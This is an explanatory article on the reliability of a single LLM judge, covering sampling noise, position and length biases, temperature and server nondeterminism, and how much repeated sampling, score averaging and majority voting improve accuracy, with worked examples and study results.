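# Repeated sampling and score averaging with a single LLM judge

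## What is a single LLM judge, and what kinds of error does it make?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare answers, usually ones written by other models. The same judge can give an answer a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next, and its choice between two answers can depend on which one comes first in the prompt. Evaluators who have only one judge, or want to pay for only one, can make its judgments more consistent by asking it several times and averaging the scores, using its probabilities for each possible score, or showing it each pair of answers in both orders. How much these methods help depends on whether an error changes from call to call or recurs every time.

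*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Zheng and colleagues wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions, where no program can check an answer against a key and human ratings are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, which works poorly when good answers can take many forms (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Generation to Judgment*). So Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, 80 two-turn questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra, and had GPT-4 judge the answers of six models. LLM judging is now routine, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) attributes a large fraction of the reported progress in language modeling to comparisons that an LLM judge decided.

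Developers also use judges to train models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took prompts designed to draw out harmful content and had a model write two responses to each. They then asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which response in each pair was better according to a given written principle. They trained a preference model on these verdicts to assign a score to any response. That score served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to produce high-scoring responses. The language model supplied all the comparisons for harmlessness, but human raters still supplied those for helpfulness. Li and colleagues list later work in which LLMs label helpfulness too.

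Some newer systems drop the preference model and use the judge's scores as the reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a small model writes eight responses to each medical or scientific question, and a judge supplies the rewards directly. The judge's mistakes then become part of what the model learns, and training can amplify even small systematic errors, according to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026).

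### Scores, comparisons and probabilities

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a rating from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and a typical reply would end "Score: 7". In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers in one prompt and either picks the better one or scores both. Given two explanations of inflation, it might reply "B" or "A: 6, B: 8". Many prompts also allow a tie.

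Comparing six models pair by pair takes 15 comparisons per question, while pointwise scoring takes six calls. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of models. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes an LLM judge as a random mapping, meaning that the question, the answers, the prompt template and the settings determine only how likely each verdict is. This is more exact than the description by Li and colleagues, who write the judge as a function that takes in answers and returns a verdict. The randomness comes from how language models produce text, which is one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a longer word, or a numeral. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,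 and the software then draws one.

Suppose a judge has written "Score:" and the next token is 6 with probability 20%, 7 with probability 50% and 8 with probability 30%. These figures are the judge's score distribution for that input, meaning the probabilities with which it would give each possible score. The mode, or single likeliest score, is 7. The expected score is the mean of the distribution, with each score weighted by its probability:

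0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

A single call returns neither the distribution nor its mean. It returns one draw, which is a 7 half of the time.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the chance of a 7 in the example rises from 50% to about 66%. In theory, the judge always gives the most likely score at a temperature of zero, but Yagubyan found that this setting reduced the variation between identical calls without eliminating it.

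Many prompts also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the judge writes before its score. This can make a judge more accurate. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong solutions to math problems, and it accepted 14 of 20 under the default prompt but only 6 of 20 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself first. A chain of thought also complicates the score distribution, because the judge samples its reasoning as well as its score. If it writes "the date is right but the treaty is wrong", low scores become likelier than if it had written "accurate and well organized" about the same answer. The score distribution for the answer is therefore an average over all the reasoning the judge might have written, while the score probabilities after one particular chain of thought are conditional on that text.

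### Four parts of an observed score

Classical test theory, the traditional statistics of examinations, puts all measurement error into one term. Generalizability theory, which *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies to essay grading, splits the error by source, for instance into raters, test items and occasions. For a single judge the useful split is this:

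observed score = true quality + systematic bias + position effect + sampling noise

Sampling noise is the part of the error that changes from one call to the next on identical input. By definition it averages to zero over many calls, because any error that remains after averaging belongs to another term. It is not negligible. In Yagubyan's tests on closely matched answers, 13.6% of repeated pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Sampling noise can't be detected from a single call, however. Anand shows this formally with a model that also has terms for the system under test, the question and the judge. With one run per item, noise can't be separated from the judge's particular reaction to that answer, so the noise level can't be calculated from the evaluation's results.

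The position effect is the part of a judge's lean that depends on where an answer appears in the prompt, so it changes when the order is reversed. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, write the judge's lean toward answer A as θ + β when A comes first and θ − β when B does, where θ is the underlying preference, the same in both orders, and β is the pull of the first slot. Running only the order with A first gives the sum θ + β, but not how much of it comes from each term.

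The advantage of coming first varies across systems, so treating it as a fixed bonus is a simplification. Anand compared a dozen systems with a common baseline and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often on average when its answer came first, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and a maximum of 25.

Systematic bias is error that stays the same across repeated calls and both answer orders. A preference for longer answers is a standard example. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

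Bias differs from judge to judge. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade one another on MT-Bench. The answers of Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the five, averaged 8.39 out of 10 with Llama 3.3 70B as judge and 5.99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a strict judge took two points off every answer, the ranking would not change. Only the part of the bias that affects answers unequally distorts a comparison. Llama put Gemini 3 Flash 0.59 points ahead of Qwen, while Claude put it 2.69 points ahead, so that part is large for at least one of the two judges.

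Changing the prompt can also shift the bias, even if the new prompt asks for the same thing. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), when the score labels were written as Roman numerals, GPT-4o's scores mostly moved closer to the reference scores, while those of DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models generally moved further away. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a rubric lists its score options also affects the score. This looks like a position effect, but the prompt contains only one answer, so there is no answer order to reverse. The error repeats on every call as long as the rubric stays fixed, so it counts as systematic bias in the four-part model.

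A single judge with a single prompt offers nothing to compare this bias against. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that no statistic computed from the scores can then separate the judge's errors from real differences between the answers. Adding judges only partly solves the problem. Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's offset from the average of their five-judge panel, and they acknowledge that a bias shared by all five would look like quality.

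### What "true quality" means in practice

An answer's true quality changes only when the answer does, and it can't be measured directly. Evaluators usually use human labels in its place. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which several people rate each item, evaluators merge the ratings into one "gold label", and a judge counts as good if it often matches the gold labels. For example, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each pair of research reports and took the majority's choice.

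Human labels also make it possible to estimate how far a judge distorts a result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that marks 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong answers as correct. With this judge, a model that is right half of the time will appear to be right 60% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). The distortion can be corrected if both rates are known, but estimating them requires answers that humans have labeled.

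The human labels are noisy too. On first-turn MT-Bench questions, two human experts agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner, and 63% of the time with ties included. GPT-4 agreed with the experts slightly more often, at 85% and 66% respectively. Zheng and colleagues interpret this to mean that GPT-4's verdicts are close to the majority view, which individual experts sometimes disagree with.

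People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

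Guerdan and colleagues separate lapses of attention from two other sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people read the task, and the effect of making someone choose one option when two seem reasonable. When they compared five commercial LLMs as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation procedure picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for these effects. Some sets of labels are more consistent. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave ratings with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so rater error is unlikely to explain much of the gap between a judge and those ratings. In general, though, a measured "bias" is a gap between a judge and a particular group of people, and part of that gap may be the people's own error.

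### A worked example and three remedies

A small example with invented numbers puts the four parts together. A judge sees answers A and B in one prompt and scores each from 1 to 10. A deserves a 6 and B deserves a 7. The judge adds 1.5 points to A because A is longer, and 1 point to whichever answer comes first. With A first, the scores are on average 8.5 for A and 7 for B. With B first, they are 7.5 and 8. The gap between them, A minus B, breaks down as follows:

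| Part of the gap (A minus B) | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | −1 | −1 |
| Systematic bias (length) | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Position effect | +1 | −1 |
| Expected gap | +1.5 | −0.5 |

Sampling noise also shifts the gap on each call by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, so individual calls scatter around +1.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other. B is the better answer, and a correct gap would be −1.

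Three methods are meant to bring this one judge's result closer to the correct gap. Repeated sampling asks the same question k times and averages the scores or takes a majority vote of the k verdicts. The expected-score method computes the mean of the score distribution directly from the judge's token probabilities, so it doesn't need many samples. In 2022, Bai and colleagues combined these two ideas by averaging the answer probabilities from five chains of thought, which they said gave a small boost. Order swapping judges the pair once with A first and once with B first, and combines the results.

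## Why does the same judge give different verdicts to the same input?

Most of the variation comes from randomly sampling the score and any reasoning before it. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but the server's arithmetic can still differ slightly between calls, which occasionally changes a verdict.

### Random scores and random reasoning

If a judge prefers answer A with probability p, two separate calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 42% when p is 0.7 and 2% when p is 0.99, so most flips happen on items where the judge has no clear preference. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises a p of 0.7 to about 0.84 and cuts the disagreement to 26%. A is still the more likely verdict, because temperature changes the gap between the probabilities but not their order.

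Numerical scores behave in much the same way. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at a temperature of zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. At all three temperatures, the judge's average scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the responses' true levels. But the responses came from three widely spaced levels, which made the ranking easy to preserve, and a point of noise matters more between two answers of nearly equal quality.

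Reasoning adds a second layer of randomness. The variance of a judge's score is the average variance of the score once the reasoning is fixed, plus the variance between the average scores that different chains of thought lead to. Suppose 40% of a judge's chains of thought mention a factual error and lead to an average score of 5, while the other 60% miss it and lead to an average of 8. If the variance with fixed reasoning is 0.25, the reasoning adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 3² = 2.16, or about 90% of the total. Always picking the most likely score at the end would barely reduce this judge's variance, because the score depends mostly on whether the reasoning mentions the error.

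The most detailed test of temperature so far supports this picture. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran each judge ten times per item at six temperatures from 0.01 to 3.0. They used 350 MT-Bench items with human verdicts and 150 harder exam questions on which GPT-5.4 supplied the reference verdicts. One prompt asked for the verdict alone, and another asked for a short explanation first. "Consistency" here is the share of consecutive runs that gave the same verdict. These are the results for Qwen3-Next-80B comparing pairs of MT-Bench answers:

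| Temperature | Consistency, verdict only | Consistency, reasoning first | Agreement with humans, verdict only | Agreement with humans, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 94% | 61% | 59% |
| 1.0 | 96% | 90% | 62% | 59% |
| 3.0 | 84% | 66% | 59% | 53% |

The judge was less consistent at every temperature when it reasoned before giving its verdict. Its agreement with humans hardly changed between temperatures of 0.01 and 1.0, which covers the settings evaluators normally use. Li, Sleem and colleagues estimate that, across all their configurations, temperatures of 1.5 or more lower consistency by 10 to 17 percentage points and agreement by only 1 to 3. They attribute part of the loss in agreement to replies that the software couldn't parse, which made up almost half of all replies in the worst configuration, at a temperature of 3.0.

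Verdicts can become much less stable without becoming much less accurate. This is probably because most flips happen on close calls, where a random change corrects a wrong verdict about as often as it makes a right one wrong.

Temperature also has little effect on some kinds of inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how often a judge contradicts itself within a pair of answers. On the harder test set, a small Qwen3 judge scored 0.379 on this measure at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9, and a larger Qwen3 judge's score rose only from 0.405 to 0.415. If random token choice caused these contradictions, they should have become more common as the temperature rose.

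### Variation at a temperature of zero

At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt can still produce different texts because computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, on an ordinary computer (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can give slightly different token probabilities.

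Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines found that the order of additions changes mainly because the server's batch size varies (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. Another common explanation, which the engineers found was not the main cause, is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable sequence.

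To measure the effect, the engineers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the relevant code with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. The replacement code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

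When a judge replies with only a score, rounding can change the result only if the two most likely scores are almost tied. Rounding has more chances to affect a judge that first writes several hundred tokens of reasoning. It can change the choice between nearly tied tokens at any point, and everything the judge writes afterwards, including the score, is then based on different text.

Hardware also affects a judge's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and finds that the outputs differ. The paper recommends storing numbers in a 32-bit format, which rounds less than the 16-bit formats. People who run their own models can do this, but those who pay for access to a commercial judge can't choose the hardware or the number format.

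These small differences do change verdicts. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that some safety judges changed their choice between two answers when asked again at a temperature of zero. The paper attributes this to the judge having given the two answers nearly equal scores internally, so that a tiny numerical change could decide between them. If so, the flip may not be much of a fault, since the judge may simply rate the answers as about equally safe. It still misleads anyone who reads a single verdict as a firm preference, and the paper advises repeating such runs and averaging them.

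Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found both kinds of variation in aisev, a tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that is used for real safety evaluations and has an LLM judge mark answers as pass or fail. The tool didn't set the judge's temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0, and on some borderline items up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs. Tamba then made 690 calls to models from two providers under several sampling settings. A temperature of zero reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. Even under greedy decoding (top_k = 1), which restricts the model to the single most likely token, one or two of the seven borderline items still flipped.

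These seven borderline items show that greedy decoding does not guarantee the same verdict every time, but they are too few and too unusual to show how often verdicts flip in an ordinary evaluation. A pass/fail threshold makes the problem worse, because a tiny difference near the threshold can flip the verdict.

### How well does a judge agree with itself?

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured the variation on a larger scale. They ran three open-weight judges (Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3 32B) three times each on three benchmarks, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article. On SummEval, it gives scores from 1 to 5 on four criteria. On MT-Bench, it picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie.

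Counting how often two runs match can be misleading, because some matches happen by chance. If a judge marks 95% of summaries as consistent, two completely unrelated runs would still agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between runs on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the example, an observed agreement of 90% gives α = 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. When verdicts have an order, alpha can give larger disagreements more weight. On MT-Bench, choosing A in one run and B in the next counts as a larger disagreement than choosing A and then a tie.

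The table shows each judge's alpha on two of the benchmarks, followed by its accuracy on SummaC. Accuracy here is the average of the judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, measured against human labels.

| Judge | α, SummaC | α, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
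| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the judges reached an alpha of 0.8, the conventional threshold for good agreement, on either benchmark. If half of the SummaC verdicts were "consistent", an alpha of 0.33 would mean that two runs of Llama disagreed on about a third of the summaries, and 0.79 would mean that two runs of Qwen disagreed on about a tenth. On MT-Bench, Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Different human raters didn't agree closely on MT-Bench either, with an alpha of 0.48, but this isn't directly comparable with the judges' scores because the benchmark has no data on how often one person repeats a verdict.

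Self-agreement also depended on the criterion being scored. On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen repeated their scores fairly well for coherence and factual consistency but very poorly for fluency. Fluency was the only criterion on which Llama was the steadiest of the three.

Adding to the prompt worked examples, an instruction to reason step by step, or both barely changed alpha on SummaC for any judge. In the study by Li, Sleem and colleagues, by contrast, judges became less consistent when they reasoned first. The difference may be partly because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one. That doesn't explain Llama, whose alpha also hardly changed (0.326 without the instruction and 0.322 with it).

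Turning sampling off made each judge repeatable, but the last column of the table shows that it did not make them more accurate. The differences from a single run are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, and none is larger than the standard deviation between runs. It is safer to say that a run without sampling was about as good as any other single run than to call the result a loss of performance, as Haldar and Hockenmaier do.

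Majority voting did better than both, by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. This makes sense for the two reasoning models, because greedy decoding follows one chain of thought, which may not reach the same verdict as most chains would. Llama's result is harder to explain. The prompt asked for a single digit. If Llama replied with only that digit, greedy decoding would pick the more likely one, which is also the verdict a vote over very many samples would reach, so a vote of three shouldn't beat it by three points. Llama's accuracy varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 2.1 points), so the gap may be partly luck.

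Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, makes the output repeat, but as with turning sampling off, that output is still one draw from the distribution. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call this "fixed randomness" in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*. They had three LLM judges choose the best of five answers to reasoning questions 100 times at a temperature of 0.25, changing only the seed. Agreement among the three judges ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across the repeats, though the extremes were rare and half of the values fell between 0.40 and 0.47. An evaluator who had fixed an unlucky seed would have got the same unrepresentative figure every time, with no sign of the problem. Even a verdict that is stable across all seeds can be wrong if the judge is biased.

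### Judges without a temperature setting

Tamba also correctly states that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting. According to Anthropic's release notes, both models return an error if a request sets temperature, top_k or top_p to anything other than the default. Developers also can't use top_k to force greedy decoding on later models, since Anthropic's software documentation lists it as unsupported on every model released after Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave out all three settings. Some older models still accept them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and people who run open-weight models on their own servers can choose any temperature.

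With the newer Claude models, an evaluator can't reduce sampling noise by changing the temperature. Averaging scores from repeated samples still works, and it matters more because it is the main remaining method.

The expected-score method is also harder to apply to models that control their own thinking. Claude Fable 5.2 controls when and how much it thinks before answering, and developers can't switch this off. The same is true of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Fable 5.2 also rejects requests in which the developer writes the opening words of the reply, such as "Score:", to get a number straight away. The chain of thought before a score may therefore change from call to call, and the score probabilities after any one chain would leave out that variation.

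When a judge picks A in one order and B when the order is swapped, the cause may be a position effect, or the judge might have changed its verdict even if the order had stayed the same. The evaluator has to repeat each order several times to distinguish these explanations.

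## How much does averaging repeated samples help, and how many are enough?

In most experiments, repeated sampling makes a judge a few percentage points more accurate at best, and three to five samples give most of the gain. One study found a gain of almost ten points, but much of that may come from how it counted ties.

### From math problems to judgments

The method comes from work on reasoning problems. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had language models solve each problem many times with a chain of thought, then took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM-540B answered 40 miles under greedy decoding, but two sampled solutions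 reached the correct answer, 25, through different reasoning. With 40 samples per problem, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which usually give most of the gain.

Their explanation is that correct lines of reasoning agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. A mistake in a math problem can lead to almost any number, so the wrong answers scatter, and the right answer can win the vote even if most samples are wrong. For example, if 40% of samples reach the right answer and the other 60% spread evenly over ten wrong numbers, each wrong number gets only 6% of the votes and the right answer wins.

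A judge that must choose between A and B has only one possible wrong verdict. If it is right on 40% of calls, the wrong verdict gets 60% of the votes and wins the majority vote. Results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, are consistent with this. PaLM gained 6.3 points there from self-consistency, compared with 17.9 on GSM8K. But PaLM was already right on 75.3% of the StrategyQA questions, so it also had less room to improve.

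Scores also differ from math answers in that they can be nearly right, so averaging them makes sense. If an essay deserves a 7, a 6 is a much smaller error than a 2. But if the answer to a math problem is 25, then 24 is as wrong as 40, and the average of several answers usually means nothing.

### Averages and votes

If the noise in one score has variance σ², the mean of k independent scores has variance σ²/k. This is because the variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of k scores has variance kσ², and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k². The standard deviation of the mean is therefore σ/√k. Averaging four samples halves the standard deviation, and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth.

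Detecting a small difference in quality can take many samples. In Yagubyan's tests on closely matched answers, the noise in a single pointwise score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The average difference between the two answers' mean scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. An evaluator would need 32 samples of each answer for a difference of 0.3 points to be twice its standard deviation, since 0.6 × √(2/32) = 0.15.

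Averaging reduces noise around the judge's mean, but that mean may be wrong. In the worked example from the first section, B is better than A by one point, but when A comes first, the judge's expected gap is 1.5 points in favor of A. The gap from a single call has a standard deviation of 1, so one call favors A about 93% of the time. The average of nine calls has the same expected gap and a standard deviation of 1/√9 = 0.33. Zero is then 4.5 standard deviations away, so the average favors A practically every time, even though B is better.

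Averaging also barely improves the accuracy of the measured gap. The length bias and the position effect shift it an average of 2.5 points from the correct gap of −1, and more calls in the same order don't change that. The typical (root-mean-square) error falls only from 2.69 points with one call to 2.52 with nine.

Voting works in a similar way. If a single call is right with probability p on a given item, the chance that a majority of k calls is right, for odd k, is

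P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k calls are right. Some values are:

| One call right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

Voting makes a judge more accurate on items it usually gets right and less accurate on items it usually gets wrong, so the overall effect depends on the mix of items.

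If a coin flip settles ties, an even number of votes wastes one call. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two votes are then exactly as accurate as one, and four are as accurate as three. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, the chance of being right with two votes is p² for two right verdicts plus half of 2p(1 − p) for a split, which adds up to p.

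When the only verdicts are A and B, majority vote and averaging always give the same winner, but with numerical scores they can give different ones. Suppose a judge gives answer X an 8 on 60% of calls and a 3 on the other 40%, when its reasoning mentions a factual error. It gives answer Y a 7 every time. X beats Y by majority vote because its most common score is 8, but loses on the average because its mean score is 6.0. The average is better if the error is real and the judge often misses it, while the majority vote is better if the judge sometimes reports an error that isn't there.

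### A ten-point gain on RewardBench 2

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging on 1,753 items from *RewardBench 2* (2025), which cover factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, precise instructions and safety. Each item is a question with four answers, only one of them correct, so a judge that guessed would be right 25% of the time. The judge saw one answer at a time, wrote a short explanation and gave a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The temperature was 1, and the models' separate reasoning mode was off. A content filter blocked a few prompts, so the GPT-5.4 results cover about 1,730 items.

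| Judge | 1 sample per answer | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Averaging eight samples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, and averaging three raised it by 6.7. The smaller models gained more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved about as much as GPT-5.4, from 72.3% to 82.7%.

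Averaging helped even at a temperature of zero, where GPT-5.4 went from 72.5% with one sample to 77.1% with eight. Lail and Markham think the remaining variation probably comes from rounding differences in the server's arithmetic.

These figures depend on a strict rule for ties. An item counted as correct only if the right answer alone had the highest average score. The share of items that ended in a tie fell from 20.4% with one sample to 4.5% with eight, because an average of eight whole numbers can fall on any eighth of a point.

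As a rough estimate, if every tie were between the right answer and one wrong answer, and a coin flip settled it, half of the ties would count as correct. Single-sample accuracy would then be 71.7 + 10.2 = 81.9%, and eight-sample accuracy would be 81.5 + 2.25, or about 83.8%. The gain from averaging would shrink from 9.8 points to 1.9.

This is an upper bound on the effect of ties, as long as the ties that remained with eight samples were similar to those with one. Picking at random would succeed less often in a three-way tie, and never in a tie between wrong answers. The real gain from better ranking is therefore probably between 1.9 and 9.8 points.

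Other evaluations treat ties less strictly. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives half a point when two answers tie, following what it describes as the benchmark's own protocol. Under that rule, a single sample would score higher and averaging would improve the score less.

Going from one sample to eight increased the share of items where a wrong answer won outright from 7.9% to 14.0%. On balance, the share of ties fell by 15.9 percentage points, with 9.8 going to the right answer and 6.1 to a wrong one. The right answer therefore gained 62% of the net reduction in ties, which is only modestly better than a coin flip.

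Averaging can break ties correctly because it gives a finer scale than whole numbers do. The scores for a given answer had an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so most calls repeated the same score. An answer that gets an 8 on 90% of calls and a 9 on the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3. On a single call, it usually ties with an answer that always gets an 8. Over eight calls, it has a 57% chance of getting at least one 9, which gives it the higher average. Tie-breaking may also be why averaging helped at a temperature of zero, where even one unusual score can settle a tie.

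The second sample alone brought 5.6 of the 9.8 points, or 57% of the gain. This fits the tie explanation, since the average of two whole numbers can fall on a half point. It also fits a reduction in noise, because the second sample removes half of the noise variance, which is 57% of what eight samples remove. Lail and Markham describe the benefit as "noise control, not new judgment", which is fair under either explanation.

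### Yes-or-no verdicts

Votes cannot tie when the judge can answer only yes or no and the number of votes is odd. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no judgments. The judge reads a long piece of work by an AI system and decides whether it meets one specific requirement, such as a rule about how to use a tool. Some items are research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, and others are records of coding agents at work, which average about 49,400. Human annotators labeled all 2,458 items.

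Peng and colleagues tested voting on a fifth of the benchmark with six judges at a temperature of 1. Their accuracy measure gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements. The table shows the six judges' average change from a single vote, in percentage points, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Votes | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.4 (−0.2 to +0.9) | +1.6 (+0.4 to +3.3) |
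| 5 | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.1) | +1.9 (−0.1 to +4.3) |
| 7 | +0.6 (+0.1 to +1.2) | +1.8 (−1.3 to +4.5) |
| 9 | +0.7 (+0.3 to +0.9) | +1.6 (−3.6 to +4.0) |

Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. The gain was larger for the coding records, where the judges were less accurate to begin with.

One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points on the coding records with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. To explain this, Peng and colleagues split the items by how often the judge was right over its nine runs. On 19.8% of the items, it was right less than half of the time. A single vote was correct on 10.5% of these, three votes on 6.5% and five votes on 4.4%. This is the pattern in the last row of the voting table above. The figure for nine votes is necessarily zero, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to sort the items.

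The size of the loss may be partly due to chance. Only 145 of the 843 coding items in the full benchmark have the label "not satisfied". If the test sample had the same proportion, it contained about 29 of them, or roughly seven in each of the four categories that the score averages over. One extra mistake on such an item would lower the overall score by almost two points, so two mistakes could account for the whole loss.

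Other experiments found that a few votes help. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three runs was more accurate than a typical single run. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), voting over three rounds of judging raised the correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven rounds brought no further overall gain.

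### Reasoning judges that can call a tie

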